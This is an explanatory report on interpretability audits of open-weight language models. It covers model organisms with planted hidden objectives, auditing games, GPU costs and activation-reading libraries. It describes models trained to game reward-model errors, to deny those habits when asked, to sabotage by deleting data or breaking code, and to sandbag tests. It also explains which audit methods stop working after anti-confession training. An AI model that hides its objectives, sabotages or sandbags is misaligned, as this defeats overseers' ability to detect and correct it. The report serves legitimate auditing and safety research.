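# Interpretability Audits Outside AI Labs: The Expertise, Compute and Tools They Need

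## What an interpretability audit involves and what the staged audits showed

In an interpretability audit, an auditor investigates an AI model by examining the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The auditor usually wants to know whether it has a hidden objective, a goal or leaning that shapes what it does and that it does not disclose when asked. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, audits its own models this way before releasing them. Outsiders could try the same on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though they would usually lack its training data.

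Developers train a language model on large amounts of data rather than programming its behaviour. During training, the model learns its own ways of solving problems, which Anthropic's researchers describe in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". A model can therefore have a habit that its developer never chose and does not know about, and that nobody can find by reading source code. Someone could also train such a habit into a model deliberately.

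### Weights, activations and two kinds of access

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer updates a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token, using information from the tokens before it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The model's weights, also called parameters, determine how each layer updates the vectors. They are set during training and then stay fixed. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in several of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights.

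The weights are what an auditor downloads. Activations exist only while the model is running and change with every prompt, so an auditor who wants to read them has to run the model and record them. Even then they are just numbers. The translation device that comes up most often in the staged audits is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

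where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are fixed directions called features, and nearly all of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any one activation. People work out what a feature stands for by collecting the passages of text on which its coefficient is large. If those passages are all recipes with chocolate in them, the feature probably has to do with chocolate in recipes.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set, which is how a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive for a large model. A LoRA adapter is a cheaper alternative that leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about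 67 million numbers. If $B$ and $A$ are 64 numbers wide (the adapter's "rank"), they hold about one million together. Almost every behaviour planted in the open-weight model organisms below is stored in adapters like this.

Black-box methods use only the text that goes into and comes out of the model. They include ordinary chatting and prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. White-box methods read or change the model's weights or activations. For example, auditors can use an SAE to read activations, or steering to change them by adding a chosen vector that pushes the replies in some direction. Someone who holds the weights can use all of these methods and can also train the model further, which customers of a closed chatbot mostly cannot do.

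### How researchers plant a behaviour

An auditor who finds no problem in a model cannot tell whether there is none or the method was too weak to find one. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, so that someone knows what the audit should find.

There are two main ways to train a behaviour into a model for an audit to find, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The researchers trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA adapters, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour. The researchers told a version of Claude without the usual refusals to play an assistant with a given behaviour, and recorded 3,000 conversations in which the behaviour appeared.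 They then fine-tuned Llama on these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, which they added so that the model would stay normal the rest of the time.

The other recipe trains the model on descriptions of the behaviour, without demonstrating it. The researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which testers observed the behaviour in an assistant named PRISM-4, and trained Llama to predict those documents like any other text. When the resulting model is told that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe, because it has learned what PRISM-4 does and predicts PRISM-4's replies accordingly.

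Models made in either way often admitted the behaviour as soon as someone asked. This made them a poor test, since the worrying case is a model that would not admit it. The researchers therefore added a second round of training against confession. A language model wrote prompts designed to extract a confession, a classifier picked out the conversations where this had worked, and another model rewrote the replies to remove the confession. The researchers then trained a new adapter either on the rewritten replies alone or on those replies together with the original confessions, marked as replies to avoid. The second method produced models that confessed less. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, the collection has 56 models. Those that had learned their behaviour from documents were generally easier to audit.

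*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents an open copy of the model in the game described below. One of the copy's habits was to write probabilities in two forms, as in "3.5% (or roughly 1:28 odds)". Before the silencing stage, when a user asked whether something in its training was behind this, the model attributed the habit to flaws in the scoring system used in its training. After it, the model replied that the odds format was "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Across 100 runs of automated interrogation, the rate of admissions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the secret, but the habits continued at about the same rate as before. Asking a model about its behaviour is therefore nearly worthless as a test once someone has trained it to deny things, though observing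 that behaviour still has some value.

### The 2025 auditing game

The experiments that follow all build on a game that Anthropic staged in 2025 about a weakness in how companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, scores the assistant's replies in place of human raters, and training pushes the assistant towards replies that score well. If the reward model misjudges some kinds of replies, the assistant can learn to exploit those errors.

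The audit target in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its pretraining text included synthetic documents about a fictional research paper, attributed to a University of Oxford group, that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were silly, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of replies that tell the user to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

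In the open copy, Sheshadri and colleagues removed every example involving five of the reward model's preferences from the preference training, but the model came to act on those five as well. A model that had only learned the other 47 as separate tricks would have ignored them. This one seems to have learned something closer to "do whatever the reward model likes", which is why people describe it as having an objective rather than a list of quirks.

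Four teams of human researchers investigated the original model without knowing what its makers had put into it. To win, a team had to find the goal behind the model's odd behavior, not just notice an example of it, such as chocolate in an onion soup recipe.

One approach was behavioural. The model had been trained not to confess when writing as the assistant, so auditors tried to get it to write as somebody else. In one version, they had it produce the user's next message. In another, they dropped the chat format and gave it a third-person passage to continue, which said that the assistant was behaving strangely, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and broke off just before giving the cause. On the original model, the first method revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. Auditors can compensate for these low rates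 by drawing more samples, which takes little compute. If the draws are independent, 30 completions of the third-person passage give about a 97 percent chance of at least one leak, and 200 generated user messages give about a 91 percent chance. However, the third-person passage requires an auditor who has already noticed the chocolate, and somebody has to recognise the leak among the completions that give other causes. Success also depends on how thoroughly the model was trained not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both methods almost completely stopped working on their open copy.

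In the white-box approach, auditors used an SAE to see which features were active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. However, the SAE in the original game had been trained on text that included the planted documents. An outside auditor would not have that advantage, and the next round of the game showed how much it mattered. Auditors could also search the training data without examining the model's internals, and could find the invented Oxford paper there by searching for reward models.

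### The automated investigator

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Four teams are also far too few for statistics, and Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors. In July 2025 the company reported on a substitute, a language model called an investigator agent. It was instructed to find out what was wrong with the target model and had tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and reading its internals. Such an agent can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can take a tool away and measure how often it still finds the problem.

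On its own, the agent solved the game in 13 percent of runs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports a range of 10 to 13 percent. The agent's main failing was sticking with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent pool the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's full write-up, adds that a single run took three to eight hours and that the pooling agent started from ten earlier reports.

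The ten reports may not have been independent, but if they were, and each had a 10 to 13 percent chance of containing the answer, at least one would contain it 65 to 75 percent of the time. The pooling agent succeeded 42 percent of the time. So in a fair share of its failures, the right answer was probably in the reports, and the agent either overlooked it or chose a different one.

The 42 percent figure may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it then used as the test. Anthropic said this might make the result unrepresentative despite its precautions against overfitting. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so they are an uncertain guide to which tools would help human auditors.

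Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning the game, but the more important finding for an outsider is that both may have depended on access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text left out the planted documents. They suggest that the SAE may have served as an indirect way to search for the incriminating documents.

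When the same researchers repeated the game in May 2026 with a newer agent, SAEs trained on generic text again did not help. A new kind of tool, which describes activations in words, let the agent find the root cause without any training data, the first time anyone had seen this happen reliably. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did better than agents that could search all the training data, because those with full access assumed the fault was in the fine-tuning data and focused their effort there.

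### Two more blind games

The difficulty of recognising a finding came up again inside Anthropic in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and tested them alongside two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. One researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the damning conversations individually, but averaging the scores hid them, and the researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The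 test was easy in one respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The result is still encouraging for people with few resources, because two hours of reading by an experienced person made the difference.

Auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on capability tests. The red team gave the benign ones distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives, to draw false accusations. A blue team of similar size could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the benign models. It had 160 person-hours to prompt the models and read their activations, then another 80 in which it could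 also train them. That is six weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the time the team spent preparing its methods beforehand.

Of these games, this one comes closest to an outside auditor's position. The blue team had an open model's weights but did not know how the model had been trained. It also had a weaker reference model that it knew to be benign, which an outside auditor may lack. But its opponents were trying to beat it, and most developers who release models presumably are not trying to defeat an auditor. The game involved only one blue team and five models, too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

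### What the lab had and what an outsider has

The table compares the resources available to Anthropic's side in the 2025 game with those that come with a downloaded model. Anthropic's side includes both the human teams and the later agents.

| | Anthropic's side of the game | Someone holding open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, by download |
| SAE | Custom-made, with the planted documents in its training text | A public one trained on general text, if anyone has released one for that model, as the company Goodfire has for Llama 3.3 70B |
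| Training data | Searchable, from the pretraining documents to the reinforcement-learning data | Usually none |
| Staff | Researchers who develop auditing methods for a living | Whoever the auditor can find, helped by agents and tools that the labs have published |
| Right answer to check against | Held by the people who built the model | None |

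## Hardware needed to run and read an open-weight model

An auditor has to run a model to read its activations, and few people own machines that can run the larger open-weight models. Auditors usually use a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once and has its own fast memory. Whether a given GPU is sufficient depends on how much memory the model needs and how much arithmetic it takes, and an auditor can roughly estimate both by hand.

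### Memory

The memory a model needs is roughly

$$\text{memory} \approx N_{\text{total}} \times b + \text{context} + \text{activations}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes each one takes up. At 16 bits, the usual precision for research, $b$ is 2. A model with 14 billion parameters then takes 28 GB. That is too much for an RTX 3090, an older gaming card with 24 GB, and it nearly fills the 32 GB of the newer RTX 5090. Llama 3.3 70B takes 140 GB and needs two data-centre cards with 80 GB each, such as Nvidia's H100.

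The context term covers the values that the model stores for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Llama 3.3 70B stores 2,048 values per token in each of its 80 layers, or about 0.33 MB per token. Once the weights are loaded, two H100s have 20 GB left, minus whatever the software uses. The full 20 GB would hold about 60,000 tokens across all the conversations running at once. A single conversation at the model's limit of 128,000 tokens would take about 42 GB, so it would need a third card.

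Auditors usually save activations to disk. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB. Recording that layer over a million tokens takes 16 GB, and recording all 80 layers takes 1.3 TB, so deciding in advance which layers to read can save a lot of storage.

### Arithmetic

Running a model over $T$ tokens takes about

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times T$$

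where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters that take part in processing each token. The 2 is there because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. In an ordinary "dense" model every parameter takes part, so $N_{\text{active}}$ equals $N_{\text{total}}$.

Some methods also need gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. The software computes them by working backwards through the layers, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run and raises the factor from 2 to 6. An auditor who trains only a LoRA adapter can skip the gradients for the original weights, which lowers the factor to about 4. The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which is small for short texts but grows with length.

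An H100 can do at most about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the software achieves 40 percent of that, processing a million tokens (several long novels) takes 70 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter model. With Llama 3.3 70B, it takes about three minutes on two H100s, or about nine if gradients are also computed. Processing speed therefore rarely prevents an audit of a dense model of this size.

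Generating text is slower than processing a prompt because a model can process a whole passage at once but must generate tokens one at a time, and the GPUs must fetch every weight from memory for each new token. Two H100s take about 21 milliseconds to fetch the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3.3 70B, so a single conversation cannot run faster than about 48 tokens a second. Many conversations can share each fetch, so generating 200 responses to one prompt in a batch takes far less than 200 times as long as generating one. This helps auditors who sample many responses to find rare failures.

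### Why the largest open models are hard to hold

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models in late 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token.

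Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. K3 has 93 layers, and all but one have 896 experts each, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. In each of those layers, the router picks 16 experts for each token, and two further experts process every token.

The auditor still has to keep all 896 experts in memory, because the next token may go to a different 16. If routing were uniformly random, a passage of just 256 tokens would use 99 percent of the experts in every layer. Real routing is less even, but nobody can know which experts a text will use before running it.

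| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Operations per token | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 14-billion dense model | 14 billion | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | 28 billion | 84 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 140 billion | 420 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 64 billion | 192 billion |
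| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 208 billion | 624 billion |

The memory columns count only the weights. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the sizes for Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 flagship. K2 needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.3 70B but 14 times as much memory. K3.1 Pro needs about one and a half times Llama's arithmetic per token and 40 times its memory. A single H100 could do the arithmetic for a million tokens of K3.1 Pro in about nine minutes, but holding the model at 16 bits takes 70 H100s.

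### What quantisation saves and what it disturbs

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software usually gives each small group of weights a shared scale factor that stretches those values to fit the group. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter. Llama 3.3 70B fits on one 48 GB card at 4 bits, or one 80 GB card at 8 bits. Quantisation also makes the model generate text faster because the card reads less data from memory for each token, though the number of operations stays the same.

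Running a model at 4 bits instead of 16 changes its activations, because every layer multiplies by slightly wrong weights and passes its error on to the next. A sparse autoencoder or any other tool trained on 16-bit activations then gets inputs slightly different from those it learned from. Features with large coefficients should mostly stay active, while features near the threshold may switch on or off, so an auditor working at 4 bits has less reason to trust a faint reading than a strong one. The damage will vary with the model and the tool, but the auditor can measure it cheaply by renting a larger machine for an hour, running a few thousand tokens at both precisions and counting how often the same features fire.

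Rounding causes more trouble when the auditor wants to compare two versions of a model. If fine-tuning changed a weight by less than a rounding step, both versions may round to the same value, which hides the change. Comparing the weights at full precision is safer and needs no GPU, since an ordinary computer can read the two files from disk and subtract one from the other. If the fine-tuning is stored as a separate LoRA adapter, the auditor can also keep the adapter at 16 bits and quantise only the base model.

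Kimi K3 differs because Moonshot AI built the rounding into its training. From the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, the company trained the model with its weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, so the 4-bit version is the original model. Anyone who trains a tool for it should record activations from the 4-bit version. The format adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which would bring the total to about 1.5 TB. The download page for the newer version, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, carries an 8-bit tag. If every weight took a byte, the files would total 2.8 TB, so it is worth adding up their sizes before renting hardware.

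### Renting and buying in late 2026

People can rent GPUs by the hour on marketplaces such as RunPod and Vast.ai. The prices below are typical ones from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collected offers on both marketplaces on 14 November 2026.

| Hardware | Memory | US dollars per hour | Largest model from the table above that it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 0.20 | 14 billion at 8 bits |
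| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 0.67 | 14 billion at 16 bits, with short texts |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 0.47 | Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1.46 | Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits |
| GB10 | 119 GB | 0.37 | Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits, slowly |
| Two H100s | 160 GB | 5.67 | Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits |
| Eight B300s | 2,150 GB | 85 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits |

At these rates, running Llama 3.3 70B over a million tokens at full precision costs under 30 cents. The auditor will spend far more on GPUs that sit idle while someone fixes the code.

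Older cards are cheaper still for anyone who can accept their drawbacks. Unit Price Index, which earns commissions on rentals, listed a machine with four RTX 3090s for $0.65 an hour on 3 December (*Cloud GPU Rental*, 2026). Its 96 GB of memory would hold Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits for about a ninth of the price of two H100s.

The price of renting an H100 depends a good deal on the seller. In mid-October, actual deals with specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of time on its H100 servers as $5.97 an hour per card. By 28 November, the going rate was $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes'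 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that hourly rentals of every type of GPU had sold out. An outside group planning an audit for a particular week should therefore book its machines ahead, or at least be prepared to use a smaller model or lower precision.

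Buying rarely makes sense for a single audit. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at 1,999 dollars in January 2025, which would pay for about 3,000 hours of renting one at the November price. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer built around the GB10 chip, went on sale that October for 3,999 dollars, or more than 10,000 hours of rental. Any rise in retail prices since then means it would take even more hours of use to break even. The Spark has 128 GB of memory to an H100's 80 GB, but its memory is about twelve times slower. At 8 bits, it could generate only about four tokens a second with Llama 3.3 70B. A hobbyist who owns a machine can, however, leave it running overnight without adding to a rental bill.

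Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a desktop. Moonshot AI's model card for K3 lists Dell's B300 server as compatible. That server has eight B300 GPUs, and renting that many costs about 2,000 dollars a day. Downloading the 1.4 TB of weights over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about three hours, which uses some 265 dollars of rental before the first prompt, unless the auditor has already put the files on cheap storage near the GPUs. The auditor could instead keep the model's experts in a server's ordinary memory, but that memory is much slower than a GPU's. With memory that runs at 500 GB a second, the model could write at most nine or ten tokens a second.

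### Shared services that expose a model's internals

Researchers who lack the hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open-weight models on its own machines and lets researchers read and change their internals over the internet for free. Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) backs it.

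A user writes a short program that specifies an operation at some point in the model's computation, such as saving the activations at layer 40 or adding a steering vector to them. NDIF runs the program on its copy of the model and sends back the results. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents this as a way to study and modify a model without having a copy of it. A company that agreed to it could in principle give auditors the same kind of access to a closed model.

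NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises three language models, Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J-6B. The last two can run on a rented card for well under a dollar an hour, so NDIF saves auditors the most money on Llama-3.1-405B, which takes 810 GB at 16 bits and would otherwise need eleven H100s. NDIF also deploys other models on request, including checkpoints, the intermediate versions that some developers save during training. Deployment on request matters a great deal to auditors, who usually suspect a particular fine-tuned model rather than the famous one it came from.

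Still, none of the advertised models is a 2026 flagship, and even at 4 bits K3.1 Pro is far larger than Llama-3.1-405B at 16 bits. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the service as one for US researchers, so a hobbyist or a civil-society group abroad may want to ask about eligibility first. Users also share the machines and depend on the host to run exactly the model they asked for. If an audit may end in a public accusation, it would be sensible to repeat the key measurements on a rented machine with weights the auditor downloaded.

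### Why a chat interface is not enough

Many companies host open-weight models and sell access through an API, an interface that other programs can call. This is by far the easiest way to use a large model. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that API prices fell over the year while GPU rental prices rose. An auditor who only wants to prompt K3.1 Pro is better off using an API than renting B300s.

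An ordinary API takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. For each token, Llama 3.3 70B passes 655,360 numbers between its layers, and the API shows the customer none of them. The customer also cannot add a steering vector, compute a gradient or attach a tool that reads activations. The host may have quantised the model or put hidden instructions ahead of the prompt, and either could change the behaviour under investigation.

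Free academic access to an open-weight model does not necessarily let an auditor read its internals. Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* describes a research computing service that offered four open-weight models in October 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, through a chat page and a standard API. Although that model's weights are public, someone using it through this service can apply only black-box methods.

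An auditor who runs the model on their own hardware can be in the same position. The quick-start command on Moonshot AI's download page for K3.1 Pro starts a server with the same kind of interface, which accepts text and images and returns only text. Reading the activations requires different software.

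## Open-source software for reading model internals

Most people who run an open-weight model for research use code from Hugging Face, the company whose website also hosts most of the weights. Its Transformers library has separate code for each model architecture, written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. PyTorch users can attach a "hook" to any part of a model. This short function runs whenever the computation reaches that part and can copy or change the numbers there. Hooks are enough to read activations, but they are tedious to write because each architecture names its parts differently. GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h`, while Llama keeps them under `model.layers`. Several free libraries hide these differences.

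### Libraries that record and change activations

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding the public tools frustrating. For years the library contained a rewritten copy of every architecture, with the same names for the same parts. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this meant every new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could cause a bug. Since version 3.0, the library has run Hugging Face's own code and applied the standard names to its parts.

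NNsight, from the team behind NDIF, also runs the original code but keeps the original names. The user writes ordinary Python inside a marked block, and NNsight runs each line when the model reaches the relevant layer. Adding `remote=True` sends the same experiment to NDIF's machines. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin layer over NNsight that adds standard names and automatic checks.

Hugging Face's code is slow at generating text, so people who serve models to many users tend to run a faster program called vLLM. The UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens* adds activation reading and steering to it. The developers of vLLM-Lens timed it generating 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model while recording one layer's activations. It was about 8 times faster than plain Hugging Face code and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. However, they had tuned it on the cluster they used for the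 test, and an unreleased version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes another vLLM-based library, built by the interpretability website Neuronpedia for its own use and then released.

| Library | Version or date | Maintainer | Models | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 3.0, April 2026, with later updates | Jonah Larson and Bryce Meyer | Over 9,000, in more than 50 architecture families | Most internal activations |
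| NNsight | 0.8.4, November 2026 | NDIF's team | Any PyTorch model | Any internal value, including gradients |
| nnterp | November 2025 | Clément Dumas | 21 architecture families | Inputs and outputs of layers and their main parts |
| vLLM-Lens | April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Tested up to one trillion parameters | Only the vectors passed between layers |
| interp-engine | First version, August 2026 | Neuronpedia | Over 50 checked against other software | 34 standard points |

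Some of this software is maintained with very little money. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* records a 2025 appeal for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a junior contributor. A total of $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the first two months. One donor counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and the evaluation group METR. Meyer later stepped back, and Larson took over as the main maintainer in February 2026. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and the SAE library SAELens, also asks the public for donations. NNsight has more secure funding because the NSF supports NDIF.

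### Packages for particular methods

SAELens trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and loads ones that other people have trained. piwheels' *sae-lens* lists four SAELens releases within five days in July 2025, from 6.0.0 to 6.3.0, so an auditor should record which version produced a result. Neuronpedia lets people browse features online, with the passages that activate each one. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced that visitors could also run Llama 3.3 70B there with Goodfire's SAE. This is an easy way to learn what features look like, but the site hosts Meta's original model, so auditors still have to run a suspect fine-tuned copy elsewhere.

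Circuit tracing tries to show how features combine to produce a particular output. The open-source package circuit-tracer replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs and imitate what part of a layer computes. It then estimates how strongly each feature influenced later features and the next token, and draws the result as a graph. The package can run on either TransformerLens or NNsight, and its tests compare the two. Each graph explains one token after one prompt, so an auditor first needs a suspicious output to trace. The auditor also needs transcoders for that model.

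Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, released a toolkit for model diffing, or finding what changed between two models. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. It then uses these averages for steering and also turns them into words. The toolkit has defaults or automated steps for several choices the auditor would otherwise have to make. For example, it reads the middle layer by default and uses a language model to search for the largest steering strength at which the replies stay coherent.

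Packaged agents do more of the investigation themselves. Petri, which Anthropic researchers released in October 2025, takes short instructions describing situations to test, turns each into a conversation with the target model and scores the transcript. The default instructions in its first version mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so it could miss more ordinary faults unless the user wrote new instructions. Petri needs only the model's text, but it can be connected to vLLM-Lens, which lets an auditor read activations during the same conversations.

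Sheshadri and colleagues also released the investigator agent they built for AuditBench. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and can chat with the target and call one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the benchmark, a run succeeds if any of the ten is right. An outside auditor who uses the agent has no answer key and must work out which of the ten guesses, if any, is right.

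### A small task from start to finish

Sheshadri and colleagues made smaller copies of their model organisms from Qwen 3 14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are good for practice because the hidden behaviours are published and the model fits on a single rented 48 GB card. Suppose an auditor wants to read the middle of this model and then steer it. With NNsight, the core of the program is:

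```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("Qwen/Qwen3-14B", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
    h = model.model.layers[20].output.save()
    guess = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h))[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

with model.trace(prompt):
    model.model.layers[20].output[:] += 4 * v
    steered = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
```

The second line loads the original model. To study an organism, the auditor would load the version with the planted behaviour instead. The first `trace` block runs the prompt and saves the activations at layer 20 of 40, which are 5,120 numbers for each token. It also applies the logit lens, a method that an anonymous blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. After its last layer, a model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its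 vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The highest-scoring tokens in $z_\ell$ are those the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. If "Russia" scores highly halfway through a model that is about to give a harmless answer, the auditor can investigate why. Early layers often produce nonsense because training doesn't require their activations to be decodable with the final matrix.

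The second block adds a steering vector $v$, which the auditor has to build first. The usual way is to write $n$ pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest reply $x_i^+$ and a dishonest reply $x_i^-$ to the same question, and average the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

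Here $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 4 in the code. A value that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the output incoherent. The code compares only the next token. To compare whole replies, the auditor would add the vector at every step of generation and sample many replies with and without it.

All of this takes a few lines of code, but the user still has to choose a layer and a token position. On Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues used layer 50 of 80 for the logit lens and layer 40 for steering. An SAE works only on the kind of activation it was trained on, so its layer is already fixed. For token position, Minder and colleagues looked at the first five tokens of unrelated text, while agents in Anthropic's auditing game looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A beginner would be wise to try several layers and positions on a model organism before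 working on a model whose secret nobody knows.

The chat template is easier to get wrong. A chat model is trained on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking, and without them it may continue the prompt as if it were a web page. The AuditBench organisms also need a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that identifies them as PRISM-4. An auditor who leaves it out may see little of the planted behaviour and wrongly conclude that the logit lens doesn't work.

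Differences between the steered and unsteered replies can also mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. One control is to steer the original Qwen model with the same vector. If it makes the same confession, the confession is probably unrelated to the planted behaviour.

### Errors that give no warning

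In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning an array of activations instead of a tuple, a short list whose first item was that array. Code written for the old format still took the first item, which was now the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. A program that added a steering vector this way would have steered only that prompt, without an error message. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. The checks in nnterp caught it on the day of the update. Each time a model loads, they test whether activations have the expected shape and whether changing them affects the output.

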